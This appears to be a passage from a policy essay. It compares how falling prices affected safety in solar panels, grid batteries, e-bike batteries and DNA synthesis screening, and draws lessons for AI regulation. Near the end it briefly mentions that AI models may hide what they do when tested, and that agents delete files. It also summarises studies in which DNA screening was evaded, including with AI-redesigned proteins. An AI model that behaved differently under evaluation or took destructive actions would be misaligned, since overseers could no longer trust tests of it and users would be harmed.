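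A warranty should give manufacturers a reason to care about quality, but it is worth little if the manufacturer disappears. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* counts more than 40 smaller companies that went bankrupt, left the market or were sold. The five largest companies cut their workforce by over 30% in 2024. A company that doubts it will exist in five years has less reason to worry about warranty claims in ten. Shavell described the same problem for companies that can't pay damages.

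Some buyers do protect themselves. The testing laboratory Kiwa PVEL quotes a manager at the solar company Enerparc who will not buy panels that failed any of the laboratory's tests. Buyers in hail-prone areas can choose panels with thicker glass, which broke in 7% of the laboratory's tests with 45-millimeter hail, compared with 61% for panels with two 2-millimeter sheets of glass. The laboratory revised its tests in April 2026 to address the new kinds of breakage (Kiwa PVEL, 2026).

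Even a small defect rate now affects millions of panels. If all of the 706 gigawatts shipped in 2025 had been 600-watt panels, there would be nearly 1.2 billion of them, and a 1% defect rate would affect about 12 million. Few of these defects would endanger anyone outside the solar farm, but there are exceptions. In one field failure, according to Kiwa PVEL, too little insulating distance at the panel's edge led to an electrical arc and a fire.

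### Grid batteries: lower prices and fewer fires

A grid battery that can run at full power for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour to install in 2025, according to Dardour and Zamora (2026). That was nearly 30% less than a year earlier and 95% less than in 2010, an average fall of 18% a year. The largest battery maker, China's CATL, stayed very profitable, earning 50.7 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 362 billion yuan, a net margin of 14%.

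Battery safety improved greatly. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, collects reports of fires and other dangerous failures at grid and commercial battery sites. Its *BESS Failure Incident Database* shows that the failure rate per unit of installed capacity fell by 99% from 2018 to 2025. The *BESS Safety Factsheet* (2026) from SEIA, the American solar and storage industry's trade association, reports a fall from more than one fire per gigawatt-hour in 2018 to 0.03 in 2025.

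Worldwide deployment grew about 65-fold between 2018 and 2023, while failures stayed at around ten a year, according to EPRI Journal (2026). The failure rate therefore fell by about 98%.

Missing reports probably don't explain the improvement. EPRI relies largely on news coverage and warns that the media missed many incidents before 2018 and 2019, which would make the early failure rate look too low and the decline too small. The age of the batteries doesn't explain it either. An older fleet would look safer, because EPRI found that 72% of failures happen within two years of installation, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Growing need for BESS quality control, risk management strategies*. But capacity grew 65-fold in five years, and at that rate about four fifths of it is less than two years old at any time.

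The growing size of battery sites is a more serious complication. If one site holds ten times as much capacity as another and is equally likely to have a fire, its fire rate per gigawatt-hour is one-tenth as high. A fire at a large site can also do more damage, but it still counts as one incident. In January 2025, a fire at Moss Landing in California forced about 1,200 people to leave their homes. The rate therefore overstates how much safer each site has become, though site size alone is unlikely to explain a 99% decline.

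The battery industry learned a good deal from early accidents. South Korea had a series of battery fires after a building boom that had outpaced safety standards, according to a report described by Utility Dive. An expert panel blamed poor installation, operation and electrical protection. In 2019 a battery in Surprise, Arizona, exploded and injured several firefighters. American standards bodies responded with tests and installation rules. In the UL 9540A test, a laboratory overheats a battery cell and measures whether fire spreads to neighboring cells. The NFPA 855 standard covers battery spacing, fire detection and explosion protection.

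Most new grid batteries use lithium iron phosphate, which costs less than the nickel-based chemistry common in earlier systems and is harder to set on fire. Part of the improvement in battery safety therefore came from switching to a cheaper chemistry and needed no extra safety spending.

### E-bikes: the same technology without the same protection

E-bikes and electric scooters also use lithium-ion batteries, but their safety record in New York City is much worse. The city's fire department counted about 30 lithium-ion battery fires in 2019 and 268 in 2023, when the fires killed 18 people. E-bikes and scooters caused most of the fires. Fires increased about ninefold in four years, so the failure rate rose unless the number of batteries grew as fast. The rate itself is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of the city's e-bikes.

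The buyer of a grid battery is in a much stronger position to find defects than the buyer of an e-bike. A 100-megawatt-hour installation costs about $14 million, so the owner can pay engineers to inspect it. Lenders also usually insist on insurance, and insurers then study the defects. The insurer kWh Analytics, for example, drew on failure data from several specialist firms, according to Energy-Storage.news. One of those firms reported that 28% of the defects it had found in complete systems were in fire detection and suppression. Insurers can use such findings to decide what to check.

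A delivery worker buying a replacement battery for a few hundred dollars has no engineer to check it and often no insurance. Two batteries can look identical even if only one has working electronics to prevent overcharging. Repair shops sometimes rebuild packs from used cells, and riders charge their batteries with whatever charger fits. When a battery catches fire in an apartment building, it can kill neighbors who had no part in the purchase.

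UL published a good standard for e-bike electrical systems, UL 2849, in 2020, before most of these fires, but compliance was voluntary. Suppose certifying a battery costs $50,000. That adds $1 per battery for a company that sells 50,000 and $100 for one that sells 500. If customers can't tell certified batteries from uncertified ones, the small seller will skip certification. In December 2022, after learning of at least 19 deaths in under two years from fires involving such vehicles, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission urged more than 2,000 companies to follow the standards.

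New York banned the sale of uncertified e-bikes, scooters and batteries in September 2023. The next year there were 277 battery fires, slightly more than before, but deaths fell from 18 to six, or from 6.7 to 2.2 per hundred fires. The law can't explain the whole drop in deaths, because people were still using old batteries and the city also campaigned for safer charging. One year of deaths is also a small sample. The old batteries may be why fires didn't fall, since a ban on new sales would reduce fires only slowly as people replaced them.

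### DNA synthesis: a fixed check on a cheaper product

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it. The same service could help someone assemble a dangerous virus. Careful companies therefore compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

Around 2000, a synthetic gene cost roughly $10 per base, the unit of DNA's code. By the late 2010s the California company Twist Bioscience charged 7 to 9 cents, a fall of a little over 20% a year. Twist's gross margin still rose from about 13% in its 2019 financial year to 51% in 2025, as more orders filled its factories.

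Carter and Friedman (2015), in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity*, argued that screening becomes a growing share of a company's costs when DNA gets cheaper but checking an order doesn't. Relative to the price,

screening share = screening cost per order ÷ (price per base × bases per order)

The table assumes that an order is for one gene of 1,000 bases and that screening costs $5, an illustrative figure.

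| Price per base | Price of the gene | Screening share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| $1 | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| 20 cents, roughly the price in 2015 | $200 | 2.5% |
| 7 cents | $70 | 7.1% |

The thinner a company's margin, the more tempting it is to stop screening. At a gross margin of 50%, the company earns $35 on the $70 gene, and dropping the check would raise that profit by 14%. At a margin of 10%, it earns $7, and dropping the check would raise that profit by 71%. Customers would hardly object, because screening protects outsiders and mostly just delays honest customers' orders.

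Much of the screening cost is for experts' time. If one order in 20 triggers an alarm, and an expert spends an hour on each at $80 an hour, the average cost is $4 per order. Software adds another $1, which gives the $5 in the example. Better software that raises an alarm on only one order in 200 would cut the expert's cost to 40 cents per order and the total to $1.40, or 2% of the price. Screening's share of the price, which worried Carter and Friedman, can therefore fall again, but only if companies can reduce false alarms without missing dangerous orders.

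Screening software has also become cheaper. SecureDNA, a nonprofit foundation, offers free screening, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, gives away a screening tool called the Common Mechanism. A small company no longer has to develop its own system, though it still has to investigate the sequences that the software flags.

Many companies screen orders voluntarily. Several of the largest founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members estimate that they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, since these companies kept screening, which is costly, through a long fall in prices. But their screening doesn't stop a criminal who finds even one supplier that doesn't screen.

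Screening has proved easy to evade. For *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A fragment is harmless alone and assembling a working virus takes skill, but the result shows that a company can spend money on screening without getting much protection. No attack using mail-ordered DNA is publicly known, so deliberate tests like this one are the only way to measure screening failures.

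AI has made it easier to evade DNA synthesis screening. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and viral proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but might still work. Screening software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Companies could install the update quickly, but it would matter a great deal if even one of the remaining 3% worked.

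### What governments have done about screening

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. The rule would have used federal research spending to protect those companies from cheaper rivals that don't screen. In May 2025, shortly after the rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement.

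Other governments have also moved slowly. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. In early 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require screening. More than a decade after Carter and Friedman's warning, the biggest markets for synthetic DNA still depended mainly on voluntary checks.

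A law requiring companies to screen would remove the cost advantage of those that don't, at least within one country. The law would be harder to apply to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. These machines can't yet easily make long genes, but as they improve, screening will have to happen inside the machine, where its owner may try to disable it.

### What carries over to AI

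Quality suffered most visibly in solar panels, where margins nearly vanished. Fire safety improved in grid batteries, whose largest maker stayed profitable, and the biggest DNA synthesis companies kept screening orders while Twist's margins grew. This fits the view that lost margins harm quality and safety more than low prices do. But grid batteries also had compulsory tests, expert buyers and a safer chemistry, so the comparison can't separate the effect of margins from the effects of these other factors.

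The products also differ in ways that affect how much they can say about AI:

| Product | Who can spot a defect | Who bears most of the harm | Can it be repaired? | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Specialist laboratories | Owner | Usually, by replacement | Yes, but it misses much glass breakage |
| Grid batteries | Expert buyers and insurers | Owner, firefighters, neighbors | Property, but not injuries | Yes, often compulsory |
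| E-bike batteries | Certifiers, rarely riders | Riders and neighbors | Property, but not injuries | Yes, compulsory in some places |
| Synthetic DNA | The seller, if it screens well | Outsiders | Perhaps not, after an outbreak | Partial |
| AI models | Developers and testers, in part | Customers or outsiders, depending on the harm | Hosted models, but not past misuse | Few accepted standards |

AI customers, like solar buyers, notice some qualities much sooner than others. The reputation models predict that thin margins endanger hidden qualities first, and solar's experience fits that prediction. Independent test results such as Gray Swan's can reveal some of these qualities in AI models, as Kiwa PVEL's do for solar panels.

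AI has an advantage in testing because every copy of a model is the same, while each sheet of glass has its own flaws. Testers can also run a model millions of times. They need about 2.3 million requests to have a 90% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million requests. If each request costs as much as the one described earlier, the test costs about $8,000 on GPT-6 Luna and $230,000 on Claude Opus 5.5. Cheaper tokens make such tests more affordable, but somebody still has to choose requests that resemble real use and recognize the failure. The drawback of identical copies is that they all share the same flaws.

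AI models may hide what they are doing, as Anthropic warned its investors, whereas batteries and solar panels behave the same whether or not they are being tested. People who want to misuse AI models also keep trying new tricks. DNA screening is a closer comparison, since its developers must keep updating it against people who disguise their orders. A standard that stays useful for ten years in batteries might last only a few months in AI.

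The cost of checking AI requests may change differently, however. Carter and Friedman's argument applies well to human review of those requests but poorly to automated filters. As AI prices fell, Anthropic's filter made up a shrinking share of serving costs.

The grid-battery industry could learn from dozens of fires because each one did limited damage. AI developers can learn the same way from wrong answers, leaked data and agents that delete files, if they report them. Learning from failures doesn't work for harms that can't be undone, such as the release of a pathogen. Fixes also don't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded, just as New York's ban didn't reach old batteries.

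Rapid growth in use makes total harm harder to reduce, even when the rate of harm is falling. Token use on Vercel's service grew more than 2.3-fold in half a year, or about 5.3-fold a year if that growth continues. Harmful incidents per token would then have to fall by about 81% a year just to keep the number of incidents constant. In a comparable case, grid batteries expanded 65-fold over five years with no lasting rise in failures, but their technology changed more slowly and most buyers had to follow standards.

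AI regulators would also have much less time to respond. New York banned uncertified batteries about four years after its fire department began counting a few dozen battery fires a year. If the price of a given level of AI capability fell even fivefold each year, that capability would be 625 times cheaper after four years.
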